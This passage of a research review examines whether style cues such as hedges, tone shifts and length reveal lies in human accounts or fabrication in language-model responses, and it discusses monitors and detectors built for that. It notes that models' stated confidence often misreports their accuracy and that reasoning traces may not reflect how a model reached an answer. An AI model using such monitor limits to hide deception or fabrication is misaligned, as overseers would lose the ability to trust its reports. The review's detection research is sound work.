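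Most of this research treats a whole text as either honest or deceptive, but a shift in style would matter most in a response that is only partly honest. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, studied the closest human equivalent. They collected 2,084 accounts from 1,042 people, who each wrote a true account and a deceptive account of the same event from their own lives, such as a job interview or a car accident. The deceptive account had to include false details that served a purpose, such as getting more money from an insurer. Participants wrote the two accounts in random order, then copied out the false parts of the deceptive one.

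In one pair, the writer describes another driver failing to stop and hitting the side of her car. The deceptive version adds that the other car approached "at quite a speed" and that her mother hurt her leg while shielding the dog. Both versions are chatty, and nothing in the style of the deceptive one shows which details are new.

About a third of the average deceptive account was false. It contained around five lies of roughly nine words each, 46 words in total. A monitor that averages style over several sentences would mix almost all of these lies with the true text around them. Participants based 46% of the lies on their own experiences and 34% on imagination. A detail borrowed from a real memory may keep the sensory richness that reality monitoring associates with truth.

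Loconte and Kleinberg trained several programs to tell the true accounts from the partly false ones. Half of the accounts were true, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counts of individual words | 55% |
| Counts of words in psychological and grammatical categories | 58% |
| Stylometry based on theories of deception | 58% |
| OpenAI text embeddings | 62% |
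| Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, trained on these accounts | 64% |

Llama-3-8B flagged 73% of the deceptive accounts but also 45% of the true ones, which is too many false positives for it to be useful as a monitor.

Loconte and Kleinberg also tested a model from an earlier project, where it had reached 79% accuracy on data whose deceptive statements were false throughout. On their data, its accuracy fell to 56%. It recognized only 35% of the deceptive accounts, down from 78%, but still recognized 76% of the true ones, close to the original 81%. They take this as evidence that partial lies are harder to detect, and not just that the model was fitted too closely to its old data. Their explanation is reasonable, but a model that tends to label unfamiliar texts "truthful" would produce much the same pattern.

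Because each person wrote both a true and a deceptive account, differences between writers can't explain the results. The differences between the two kinds of account were small. Across the whole dataset, 16 of 118 measures of word use differed significantly. The largest effect (d = 0.26) was for words about other people and social life, which were more common in the true accounts. Some differences contradicted the theories. Deceptive accounts contained slightly more contrast words such as "but", and true accounts contained more third-person pronouns. Deceptive accounts also had slightly more words about thinking, the opposite of what Hauch and colleagues had found.

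The purpose of a lie had a clearer effect. People who exaggerated their experience to get a job wrote more positively than when they told the truth (d = 0.52). People who exaggerated the harm from a car accident wrote more negatively (d = 0.61). Deceptive accounts contained significantly more tentative words in only one of the eleven categories of event, in which participants had to talk a ticket inspector out of a fine.

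None of these programs searched for the point where a lie began. Participants' markings would allow such a test, but Loconte and Kleinberg used them to describe the lies and to check whether accounts with more false material were easier to classify. Those accounts were slightly easier to classify. They also mention an earlier study in which researchers compared the suspect part of a statement with a truthful part of the same statement. That method, which closely resembles using the opening of a response as the norm for the rest, did not improve detection.

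Experts have nevertheless drawn conclusions from this kind of contrast. Hauch describes a German rape trial that ended in acquittal in 2011. Two psychologists concluded that the accuser's statement was probably not based on real experience. According to press reports, one reason was that she described the critical events in less detail than was usual for her. Nobody established what had happened, so we can't tell from this case whether the inference was correct.

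The labels "honest" and "deceptive" are also less reliable than they seem. In an experiment by Markowitz, which Loconte and Kleinberg describe, people wrote honestly or deceptively about their friends and then marked the deceptive parts. They marked 37% of the deceptive texts and 29% of the supposedly truthful ones. If honest accounts contain that much falsehood, a program trained on labels for whole texts is learning from two groups that differ only slightly in how much deception they contain.

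### What might apply to a language model

The theory that lying takes more mental effort does not obviously apply to language models, which ordinarily do about the same amount of computation for each word whether the sentence is true or false. Some models write out their reasoning before the final answer, in what is called a reasoning trace, and they could spend longer on a lie there. But the extra work might make the final answer smoother rather than clumsier.

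Distancing depends on a wish to avoid blame or discomfort, which a model may not have. A model could still imitate it, because its training data include many stories in which liars dodge and stammer. A model playing a dishonest character may write the way people expect liars to sound, though a model that lies without playing such a character might not. Only experiments on models told to deceive can show whether this imitation happens.

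Reality monitoring depends on a difference between memory and imagination. A chatbot describing a mill fire did not see it, so neither a true nor a false account comes from experience. The nearest equivalent may be how much its training data contained about the fire, but a lack of information need not make the answer vague. A human liar may avoid giving an exact date because someone could check it. A model that does not avoid checkable details can invent a date and an investigator's name as easily as it can write a vague phrase such as "in due course".

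A model can write persuasively without human psychology. If instructed to sell a product, it will probably write enthusiastically, just as the job applicants wrote more positively when they exaggerated, but it will do so whether or not its claims are true.

One advantage of studying models rather than people is that researchers can ask the same model the same question thousands of times, with and without a reason to lie, and so avoid the small samples that worry Luke. They could then measure even a very small effect precisely, though this would not make the effect larger or more useful for judging a single response.

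## Whether fabricated passages read differently from accurate ones

A language model writes true and false statements by the same procedure. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues (2025) write this in *HALLUSHIFT* as drawing each token x_t from the distribution P(x_t | x_<t), where x_<t is everything before it. The formula does not depend on whether the finished sentence will be true.

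Training teaches a model the usual form of a statement as well as particular facts. A model that has read many sentences about countries' Olympic debuts can learn that they end with a year and a host city, even if it never learned the year for a given country. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2025) quotes a model's claim that Cape Verde "participated in its first Summer Olympic games in 2000 in Sydney". The country's first Games were in Atlanta in 1996. Correcting the year and the city would not change the sentence's style.

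The model may have been unsure of the year, with its probability spread over several candidates, but the reader sees only the one it picked. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Snel and Oh that measured this spread. The spread identified the first token of a fabricated stretch with an AUC near 0.8, but did little better than chance on the tokens that followed. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random false item higher than a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The drop after the first token makes sense because once the model has written "2000", "Sydney" is an easy continuation.

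*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave false and accurate answers almost the same average token probability, so this measure separated them with an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.54. But results vary across models. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a similar measure averaged an AUC of 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.57 for Mistral-7B.

A model can fabricate without changing its style. Only experiments can show whether its style changes often enough during fabrication to be a useful signal.

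### The 2019 experiments

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that people change their style when they deceive, while language models keep a consistent style whatever the purpose. They tested this with Grover, a language model trained on news articles. With an added classification layer, Grover can classify text as well as write it. They trained the classifier on labeled examples for each task. It learned its own features from these examples instead of counting hedges or function words, so it could respond to content as well as style.

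Their first dataset simulates a writer using a model to extend a news story. They took CNN articles that came with questions and answers, added a question to the end of each article, and had Grover write a one-sentence answer. They discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and checked the rest by hand, labeling an answer false if it contained at least one false statement. Finally, they deleted the sentence in the article that gave the correct answer. In one example, the article reports that Argentina's president, Cristina Fernandez, called for dialogue over a grain tax. Grover instead named one of Fernandez's opponents, Hilda Duhalde, and invented a job title for her.

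The second dataset consists of altered *New York Times* articles. The researchers deleted "not" or "no" in some places and inserted the same number elsewhere, choosing positions where the language model GPT-2 gave a negation the highest probability. One altered article says that Betsy DeVos, the nominee for US education secretary, suggested some school officials should "not" be allowed to carry guns to defend against grizzly bears, the reverse of what the original said.

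They also tested whether the classifier could tell machine writing from human writing, with no attention to truth.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detect one machine-written sentence at the end of a human-written article | 95% |
| Tell Grover's answers from human-written answers | 83% |
| Tell Grover's false answers from its true ones | 71% |
| Detect articles with 10 altered negations | 65% |
| Detect articles with 6 altered negations | 65% |
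| Detect articles with 2 altered negations | 53% |

Comparing the second and third rows is the most informative because both concern a single answer at the end of a CNN article. The classifier was clearly better at determining who wrote the answer than whether it was true.

However, 71% is well above the 51% that a program would get by always choosing the more common label. The signal in this dataset is therefore weak rather than absent, although Schuster and colleagues titled their section on these results "Stylometry Fails to Detect Machine-Generated Misinformation". Some of the signal came from length, because an answer with several statements has more chances to include a false one. A simple program that used only length reached 56%, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 62% on false answers of up to ten words. Some of the rest may have come from content, because the classifier read the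 whole article and could have noticed that an answer fitted it badly. The share that came from style is therefore unknown, and probably smaller than it appears from the 71% figure.

The classifier's precision and recall on false answers imply that it also flagged more than a quarter of the true ones. A volunteer who did the same task on about 100 examples had an F1 of 0.68, close to the classifier's 0.71. A second volunteer, who could look things up, scored 0.84.

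The altered negations are weaker evidence about fabrication. Journalists wrote nearly every word of those articles, and moving a "not" can make a text false while leaving its style almost unchanged. The classifier's failure shows that such falsehoods exist, but not that a model's own inventions are equally hard to detect. The classifier also caught only 47% of the altered articles with ten changes, which the accuracy figures don't show. Some of the labels were doubtful too. When the researchers examined altered articles that human readers had taken for genuine, they found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of cases.

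Grover and GPT-2 both date from 2019, and their prose was much rougher than that of current models. Fabrications by later models might be harder to detect because the prose is smoother, or easier because developers have trained the models to express doubt. The experiments also gave each article a single label, so they did not test whether a classifier could find where the false part began.

### 220 features of GPT-3's answers

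Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*. They measured 220 features of short answers by four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, such as the variety of adjectives and the number of syllables per word. They then trained a classifier to predict from them whether an answer was truthful. The questions came from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions in 38 categories that tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

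For Davinci, the largest model, the classifier was right 75.6% of the time. But 642 of Davinci's 836 answers were untruthful, so a program that labeled every answer "untruthful" would have been right 76.8% of the time. The results for the other models were similar.

| GPT-3 model | Classifier | Always "untruthful" |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Babbage | 71.9% | 73.9% |
| Curie | 78.7% | 76.4% |
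| Davinci | 75.6% | 76.8% |

Only Curie's classifier did better than always giving the same answer. Its lead was about four answers in a test set of roughly 160, which could easily be luck.

Besides Davinci's answers to TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues collected its answers to 500 elementary science questions from OpenBookQA, where the same method reached 72% accuracy. When they trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to between 24% and 26%, well below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. This is most likely because each classifier had mostly learned to give the more common label in its own training data, and that label differed between the two datasets. A program that called every answer truthful would have scored 23% on Davinci's TruthfulQA answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier was often biased toward one label, which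 they attribute to the small amount of data.

The individual features were also weak predictors. On TruthfulQA, the strongest was the variety of adjectives, which had a correlation of 0.114 with truthfulness and accounted for about 1% of the variation. The best predictors were different on OpenBookQA, where untruthful answers contained more numerals and truthful ones had a more varied vocabulary. Human cues to lying also change with the subject.

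A classifier of this kind can also learn the type of question instead of the style of a false answer. One of the ten strongest features on TruthfulQA was how often an answer named a nationality, religion or political group. Answers to questions about national stereotypes will contain such names, so if the model tends to get those questions wrong (or right), the names predict its accuracy regardless of style. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) examined 369,837 questions and found that models fabricated more when a question was underspecified or had deeply nested clauses. Answers often repeat the wording of their questions, so a classifier can pick up these features from the answers too. Researchers could check for this by testing the classifier on whole categories of question left out of its training data.

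TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as a truthful answer, and that reply is easy to recognize by its form. A classifier that spots it has detected an admission of ignorance, which is little evidence of how fabricated answers read.

### Length and storytelling

Of the simple surface features, length has predicted errors most consistently. *The Illusion of Progress* tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of factual questions. Incorrect answers tended to be longer, and length alone predicted errors with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.73. However, the study counted refusals as errors, and refusals are usually longer than a name or a date. The pattern also held for a newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that describe chest X-rays, length predicted the model's fabricated findings with an AUC of 0.90.

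As with Grover's answers, a longer response has more chances to be wrong somewhere. Suppose each sentence has an independent 10% chance of containing a fabrication. A three-sentence response then has a 27% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9³), and an 18-sentence response has an 85% chance. These happen to match the rates that *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) gives for the shortest and longest fifths of one model's responses. The real responses may not have had those lengths, but the example shows that fabrication can be strongly linked to length without any change of style. A monitor also can't use a response's length to work out which sentence to check.

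In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) trained a model to score how much a text resembles a story, then applied it to three collections of dialogue that contained both fabricated and accurate replies. The fabricated replies were more story-like in all three. If that holds generally, a monitor that flags only stiff, official prose would miss many fabrications, because they would read more like anecdotes.

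The effect was much smaller in HaluEval, the collection that best represents a chatbot, where ChatGPT wrote the fabricated replies. Fabricated replies there scored 0.655 on average and accurate ones 0.638, a d of about 0.1. In FaithDial, where people wrote the replies, d was about 0.6. FaithDial's accurate group also included generic and uncooperative replies, which are unlikely to sound like stories whoever writes them.

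Some of the difference between fabricated and accurate passages can come from how researchers assembled the benchmark, as with the collections of fake reviews written by people. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a detector that uses a model's internal states. It scored 0.96 on answers supplied by HaluEval but only 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. A measure of style could show a similar drop, so a test on ready-made false answers may not predict how a monitor would perform on false answers a model writes itself.

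### How newer detectors find fabrication

Most later work relies on information that a reader of the response doesn't have. HalluShift, a method from Dasgupta and colleagues, measures shifts inside the model rather than in the style of its response, although they do describe responses that begin accurately and drift into misinformation. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and HalluShift calculates how much the internal numbers change between layers that are two apart. It averages these changes over the whole response, which was at most 64 tokens long in their tests.

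HalluShift adds several measures of token probability. One is the average change in the model's confidence from one token to the next, which is the closest the method comes to measuring a break within the text. A small neural network then combines all the measures into one score per response. On TruthfulQA, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 with Llama-2-7B (2023) and 0.93 with Llama-3.1-8B (2024).

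One of its examples shows why this success is little evidence of a difference in wording. Asked whether rats are good at cooking, Llama-2-7B gave two different answers on separate attempts. HalluShift scored "No, rats are not good at cooking" at 0.47 and "Yes, rats are able to cook" at 0.99. The sentences are about equally long and plain, so a measure of style could barely distinguish them.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu later tested 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B, and their version of HalluShift did no better than chance, scoring 0.43 on TruthfulQA. It used only the distance between two layers, without the probability measures or the trained network, so the result does not refute the full method. But it is a reason to retest the full method on newer models.

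HalluShift evaluates a whole response, while other detectors are designed to mark the fabricated words. Many researchers test these other detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 responses by six models from 2023, including GPT-4. The models answered questions, described data or summarized news using material supplied with the request. People marked every passage that contradicted this material or had no support in it.

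In *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, Ogasa and Arase (2025) try to detect fabricated passages using attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They have a second model read the response and look for unusual patterns in its attention weights. Their best F1 scores ranged from about 0.45 on summaries to 0.56 on answers to questions. In one example, an article says US national parks will be free on a Saturday and Sunday, and the summary extends this to "April 18-19 and 25-26". The detector marked the dates almost exactly, though they look like any other dates in a news summary.

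Vemula and Krishnamurthy use Llama-3.2-3B to generate 20 further answers to the same question, then mark the parts of the original answer that these do not repeat consistently. They reason that a model will keep giving a date it has learned but vary one it has made up. The method worked poorly in English, where its overlap with human markings was roughly 0.35 to 0.37, compared with 0.35 for marking every character as fabricated.

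A third approach compares the response with its source. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, hide each word of the response in turn and have a model try to recover it from the source document. They mark the word as fabricated if the model can't recover it with confidence. In one response, a law applies to employers with "twenty or more employees" where the source says "four to fifteen". Their method found 83% of the fabricated text in answers to questions, but only 41% of the text it marked was fabricated. In a manual check, it missed 32 of 41 words that contradicted the source, compared with 12 of 71 that the source neither supported nor contradicted.

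All these methods can work even when fabricated and accurate passages are worded identically. The same summary would have been accurate for an article in which the parks were free on both weekends. A detector given the source can score the summary differently in the two cases, while one given only the summary must score it the same. Sampling detects disagreement between many answers, each of which may read normally on its own. These detectors could therefore perform well even if fabricated passages contained no stylistic breaks. Their results don't rule breaks out either, because none of these experiments measured style.

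### Tests of style alone

Apparently, no test published in 2025 or 2026 measures whether surface style alone can identify the fabricated part of a chatbot's response. *Ask a Local* (2025) lists the four usual ways to find fabrication within a text: marking it by hand, checking outside data, training a detector on labeled examples, and examining a model's probabilities or attention. A trained detector could in principle learn style, but those tested on RAGTruth generally also take the source as input. *Beyond ROUGE* (2025) uses only counts of word sequences, but it classifies whole texts.

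Itkin's detector comes closest to testing whether fabricated passages read differently from accurate ones. It scores every token in a RAGTruth response using 33 features and takes the neighboring tokens into account. It reached an AUC of 0.845 with all the features and 0.832 with only its 20 text features. Those 20 include some surface properties, such as word length, capital letters and digits, but they also record whether each word or short phrase appears in the source document. The main results do not separate the two kinds, so the high score may owe little to style.

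*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) tried to detect invented passages in transcripts by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. Without the features that depended on a correct transcript, one of its classifiers found only 15.5% of the inventions. This is only a hint that fabrications are hard to detect without a correct text for comparison, because Whisper is not a chatbot and may fabricate differently.

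Researchers could use RAGTruth to properly test whether fabricated passages read differently from accurate ones. They would hide the source documents, replace names and numbers with placeholders, and compare each sentence that contains a fabrication with accurate sentences from the same response. Comparing within a response matters because the six models differ in style and in how often they fabricate, so a detector trained on all of them could improve its score just by recognizing which model wrote the text. Itkin found that one group of features, based on how predictable each word is, worked partly by recognizing the model.

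Such a test would have little text to measure. Itkin reports that half of the fabricated passages in RAGTruth are at most five tokens long, far too short for the standard grammatical measures. A change of style might extend to the whole sentence, as in the mill response, and would then be easier to detect. But many of the marked passages are only a few invented words in an otherwise accurate sentence, like the wrong dates for the national parks.

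## Hedging and tone as signals of error

Hedges are easier to test than stylistic breaks. A program can count the hedges in each response and compare the counts for right and wrong answers, without identifying where a passage begins or what the model believed. Researchers who have done this generally find more hedges in wrong answers, but the difference is usually small and concerns error rather than dishonesty.

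### Hedges in reasoning traces

The most detailed test is in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025). Two models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each attempted 4,428 mathematics problems of graded difficulty from Omni-MATH and 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test covering many subjects. The models had to give an explanation, a short answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. The researchers also saved each model's reasoning trace and searched it for signs of error.

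The study's hedging rate is the share of sentences in a trace that contain at least one hedge from a fixed list, such as "might", "perhaps" or "it seems that". In all four combinations of model and test, traces with higher rates tended to end in wrong answers.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Correlation of hedging rate with accuracy (r) | Variation accounted for (r²) | Approximate effect size (d) |
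|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | 72.5% | −0.24 | 6% | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Omni-MATH | 69.1% | −0.14 | 2% | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Humanity's Last Exam | 8.6% | −0.10 | 1% | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Humanity's Last Exam | 9.2% | −0.04 | 0.2% | 0.14 |

Even in the strongest case, hedging accounts for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy, a share found by squaring the correlation. The weakest correlation, Claude's on Humanity's Last Exam, was not statistically significant.

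The last column converts each correlation to the effect size used earlier for human cues to lying. DeepSeek-R1's hedging on Omni-MATH separates its right and wrong answers about as well as the amount of detail separates true accounts from lies, which is not well enough to judge a single answer. The conversion also shows that the correlations on Humanity's Last Exam are low partly because a correlation shrinks when one group is much smaller than the other. DeepSeek-R1 got so few of those questions right that even a fair-sized difference in hedging produces a correlation of only −0.10.

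Difficulty probably explains much of the link between hedging and errors. The median hedging rate was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on the harder Humanity's Last Exam. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge that hard questions within each test could also cause both hedging and errors. This doesn't matter to an operator who only wants to find likely errors, but it is a problem for a monitor that looks for stylistic breaks. A response that moves from an easy part of a question to a hard part may contain more hedges in its second half even when every sentence is correct.

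The list of hedges is also broad. It includes "would", "should", "almost" and "mainly", so the sentence "this would give x = 4" counts as hedged although it expresses no doubt. Such noise may partly explain why the correlations are weak.

### Words that predict errors better than hedges

Individual words predicted errors better than the hedging rate did. For every common word, the researchers divided the accuracy of responses whose traces contained it by the model's average accuracy on the same test. The words with the lowest ratios included "complexity", "guess", "stuck" and "hard". DeepSeek-R1 was right on 72.5% of the Omni-MATH problems overall, but its ratio for "guess" was 0.42, so it was right on only about 30% of the problems where the word appeared in its trace. For Claude the ratio was 0.80, or about 55% right, which makes "guess" a much weaker sign of error than it was for DeepSeek-R1.

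"Guess" and "stuck" describe how the work is going, whereas "perhaps" weakens a claim. In these traces, such descriptions seem to be more informative than hedges, much as a student who writes "I'm stuck" in the margin tells the teacher more than one who writes "the answer is probably 12".

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right from the 25 words most consistently linked to errors. Adding the hedging rate did not significantly improve the predictions. Their Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.354 on Omni-MATH and 0.229 on Humanity's Last Exam. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 0.354 corresponds to being right about 68% of the time. A rule that marked an answer wrong if any of the five strongest words appeared in the trace scored 0.305 and 0.215.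 The models' own confidence scores did little better than guessing, at 0.065 and 0.085.

The words may not measure uncertainty alone. The 25 include "four", "per", "called", "positions" and "combination", which look more like the vocabulary of particular kinds of problem. Both models did worst on discrete mathematics, which includes counting arrangements. They were right 58% and 55% of the time there, compared with 78% and 76% in algebra. A classifier that learns the word "combination" may therefore have learned to recognize a hard subject. Length could also contribute, because a long trace has more chances to contain any given word, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Omni-MATH was about 6 percentage points lower for every extra thousand words. The researchers also chose the words for their consistency across both tests, so training on one test and checking on the other is not a fully independent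 trial.

Confident words were much less informative. Only "so" was associated with higher accuracy in all four combinations, and the researchers attributed that to chance. A monitor reading these traces could learn something from "guess" but very little from confident language.

### Shifts in tone

The same study comes close to testing for stylistic breaks. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues asked another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to rate the most positive and most negative emotion in each trace on a scale from −1 to 1, and to report which came first. They call the gap between the two ratings "sentiment volatility", which is positive if the tone rises and negative if it falls. For example, a trace that starts at −0.1 and later peaks at 0.2 has a volatility of 0.3.

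On Omni-MATH, accuracy was highest at a volatility of about 0.1, where the tone is nearly level but brightens slightly, and it fell on both sides. Larger changes in tone therefore went with more errors, whether the tone became gloomier or more cheerful. There was no pattern on Humanity's Last Exam, where accuracy was near 9% at every level of volatility and so had little room to vary.

The Omni-MATH result fits the idea that shifts in style accompany errors, but it is weak evidence that a monitor could use them. Each trace gets a single number, which doesn't show where its tone changes or how often. Longer texts also tend to have emotional extremes that are further apart, simply because they contain more text, and longer traces on Omni-MATH were less accurate anyway. Repeating the analysis after removing differences in average tone gave the same curve, but that does not rule out an effect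 of length. Adding tone to the 25 words did not significantly improve predictions on the other test.

Claude's traces tended to become slightly more positive in tone as they went on, while DeepSeek-R1's often became less positive. An operator who set the same threshold for both models would flag ordinary traces from one more often than from the other.

### Traces are not answers

All of these measurements come from reasoning traces, where models try things out. A model may write "let me guess" in its trace and then state the result without hedging in its answer. The confidence scores suggest that answers often left out the doubt expressed in the traces. On Humanity's Last Exam, the scores differed from the models' true accuracy by an average of 78 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 85 for Claude. Both models were wrong more than nine times out of ten, so errors that large mean they usually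 reported high confidence.

A monitor that reads only final responses may not find the same words there, and those words may not mean the same thing. Even when an operator can read the trace, it is unclear how well the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues cite evidence that it sometimes does not. A word can still help predict errors when the reasoning is not an accurate report, but it is then poor evidence of what the model believed.

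### Explanations of classroom labels

In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, a study of newer models, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues had GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet label what teachers said in mathematics lessons. The labels were six "talk moves", such as restating (repeating a student's words exactly) and pressing for reasoning (asking a student to justify an answer). The models also had to write a concise explanation for each label they applied. Unlike reasoning traces, these explanations are given alongside the label, so they are closer to the ordinary responses that users see.

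The researchers compared the labels with those of trained educators, then tried to predict which labels were wrong from the wording of 30,300 explanations. Their best classifier had an F1 of 0.830, a precision of 0.807 and a recall of 0.854. (The paper's introduction gives a range for F1 of 0.830 to 0.854, but the results list 0.854 as recall.) The recall appears to be for correct labels. If so, the published figures imply that about 46% of the labels were wrong, and that the classifier caught roughly three-quarters of the wrong labels and rejected about 15% of the correct ones. That is far better than any classifier of human lies described above that used an honest comparison on the same subject.

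Explanations of wrong labels were usually longer, and according to the paper's abstract they were five times more likely to rely on hedges such as "might" and "could". They also contained more words like "think" and "realize". Explanations of right labels contained more causal words such as "because", at 0.18 per hundred words compared with 0.12. At about 20 words per explanation, that is one causal word in every 28 right explanations and one in every 42 wrong ones, too few to help in judging a single explanation.

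Much of the classifier's success probably came from content. It used the frequency of up to 3,227 words, and many of the most useful ones relate directly to the definition of a talk move. An explanation of a "restating" label was likely to be right if it contained "verbatim" and wrong if it contained "rephrase", since a teacher who rephrases a remark has not restated it. In the second case, the model's explanation in effect contradicted its label, and a careful reader could spot that without noticing anything about the style.

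Hedges are hard to count properly, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained one of its labels by describing a teacher's point that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" of a floating object. The label was wrong, and Ahtisham and colleagues read "might not be" as a sign of the model's uncertainty. But the "might" is part of the teacher's point, and Gemini expresses no doubt about its label. A word count can't distinguish a "might" that expresses the model's own doubt from one that belongs to an idea it is describing. This problem will be common in chatbot responses, which often report what other people think.

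The method's performance varied by model, with an F1 above 0.85 for explanations by GPT-5 and o3 but only 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers suggest that as models become more fluent, their wrong explanations look more like right ones, so the method may become less effective. Performance also depended heavily on the task. For the talk move of getting students to respond to one another's ideas, the general classifier had an F1 of 0.15, and one trained only on that move reached just 0.46. Right explanations in that category were also longer than wrong ones, the reverse of the usual pattern.

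### What a particular hedge is worth

Averages treat all hedges as equal, but "almost certainly" and "I'm not sure" ought to carry different information. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured the difference. An epistemic marker is a phrase that expresses how sure the writer is, so the term covers expressions of certainty as well as hedges. They define the marker confidence of a phrase as the accuracy of the answers that contain it:

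Conf(W, D, M) = (number of right answers containing W) / (number of answers containing W)

The marker confidence of a phrase is the share of answers containing it that are right, measured for one model on one set of questions. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 40 answers to a set of legal questions and 30 of them are right, the phrase's marker confidence is 0.75 for that model and that set. This value need not match what people mean by the phrase. A model could write "perhaps" whenever it was 90% likely to be right, and an operator who knew this could still use the word to judge its answers if the model was consistent.

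The researchers tested seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, on seven sets of questions about subjects such as law, medicine and arithmetic. The models were fairly consistent within one set, where marker confidence measured on some of the questions predicted accuracy on the rest with an average error of about 8 percentage points. When the researchers applied the values to a different set, the error rose to about 18 points, slightly higher than the error from asking the model for a percentage.

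The accuracy of answers given with a particular phrase typically varied between question sets by about 23% of its average. For a phrase that was right 70% of the time overall, that is a variation of around 16 points from one subject to another. Most of this variation followed the difficulty of the questions. When a model did well on a set, all its phrases looked reliable, including the doubtful ones. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed between sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 means the order is always the same and 0 means the order on one set doesn't help predict the order on another. Rankings were somewhat more stable for larger models, but the highest correlation was only 0.37.

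Liu and colleagues also criticize the models for hardly ever using a phrase that reliably marked a wrong answer. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and question set had any phrase with a marker confidence below 10%. This criticism is a little unfair, since six of the seven sets consisted of yes/no or multiple-choice questions, which a model guessing at random would get right more than 10% of the time. The result is still useful to anyone building a monitor, because it means that many of the most doubtful-sounding answers were right.

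An answer can be wrong even though the model is consistent about it, so accuracy is not the best test of whether a hedge reflects the model's own uncertainty. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore replaced accuracy with an estimate of internal confidence. They ask the model the same question several more times and count how many of the new answers contradict a given sentence:

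conf(s) = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict s) / (number of new answers)

If 3 out of 10 new answers contradict a sentence, its confidence is 0.7. The internal confidence of a hedge is the average confidence of all the sentences that contain it. The study tested 13 models, including GPT-5 from 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026, on 11 sets of questions.

The values were again steadier within a set of questions, with an average error of about 0.12, than across sets, where it was about 0.20. They were also bunched together, so phrases expressing strong and slight doubt often went with nearly the same internal confidence. The bunching was tightest in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models were usually more stable, but not better at using different phrases for different degrees of doubt.

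The ranking of phrases was more consistent between sets than their values were, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 in 11 of the 13 models. However, the researchers had counted the absence of any hedge as one of the phrases, and most of the agreement disappeared when they removed it.

| Model | Rank correlation, counting "no hedge" as a phrase | Rank correlation, hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
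| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Most of these models consistently separated sentences that needed a hedge from sentences that did not. A monitor would do better to record whether a sentence contains a hedge than to give "possibly" more weight than "probably". Gemini 3.1 Pro did not make even this distinction consistently, with a rank correlation of only 0.32 before the researchers removed anything.

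Both studies asked the models to express their uncertainty. Liu and Cohan instructed them to use at most one hedge per sentence, and only when uncertain. A chatbot in ordinary use has no such instruction, so it may hedge less often and in different ways. A model that has learned a popular misconception will also repeat it every time and score close to 1 on internal confidence, so hedges that match that confidence would not flag the error.

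### How models learned not to hedge

The usual problem in 2023 was that models seldom hedged. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2 70B, on 284 multiple-choice questions with 49 different prompts. With a plain prompt, only about 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for one, about 65% did. Across nearly all the prompts, expressions of certainty, such as "I'm confident", were more common than hedges, appearing in 20% of answers compared with 14%.

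The answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time on average. Hedged answers were wrong 68% of the time, so a hedge did indicate a higher chance of error. But the models hedged less often than they expressed certainty, so about as many wrong answers expressed certainty as hedged. A reader who checked only the hedged answers would have missed most of the errors.

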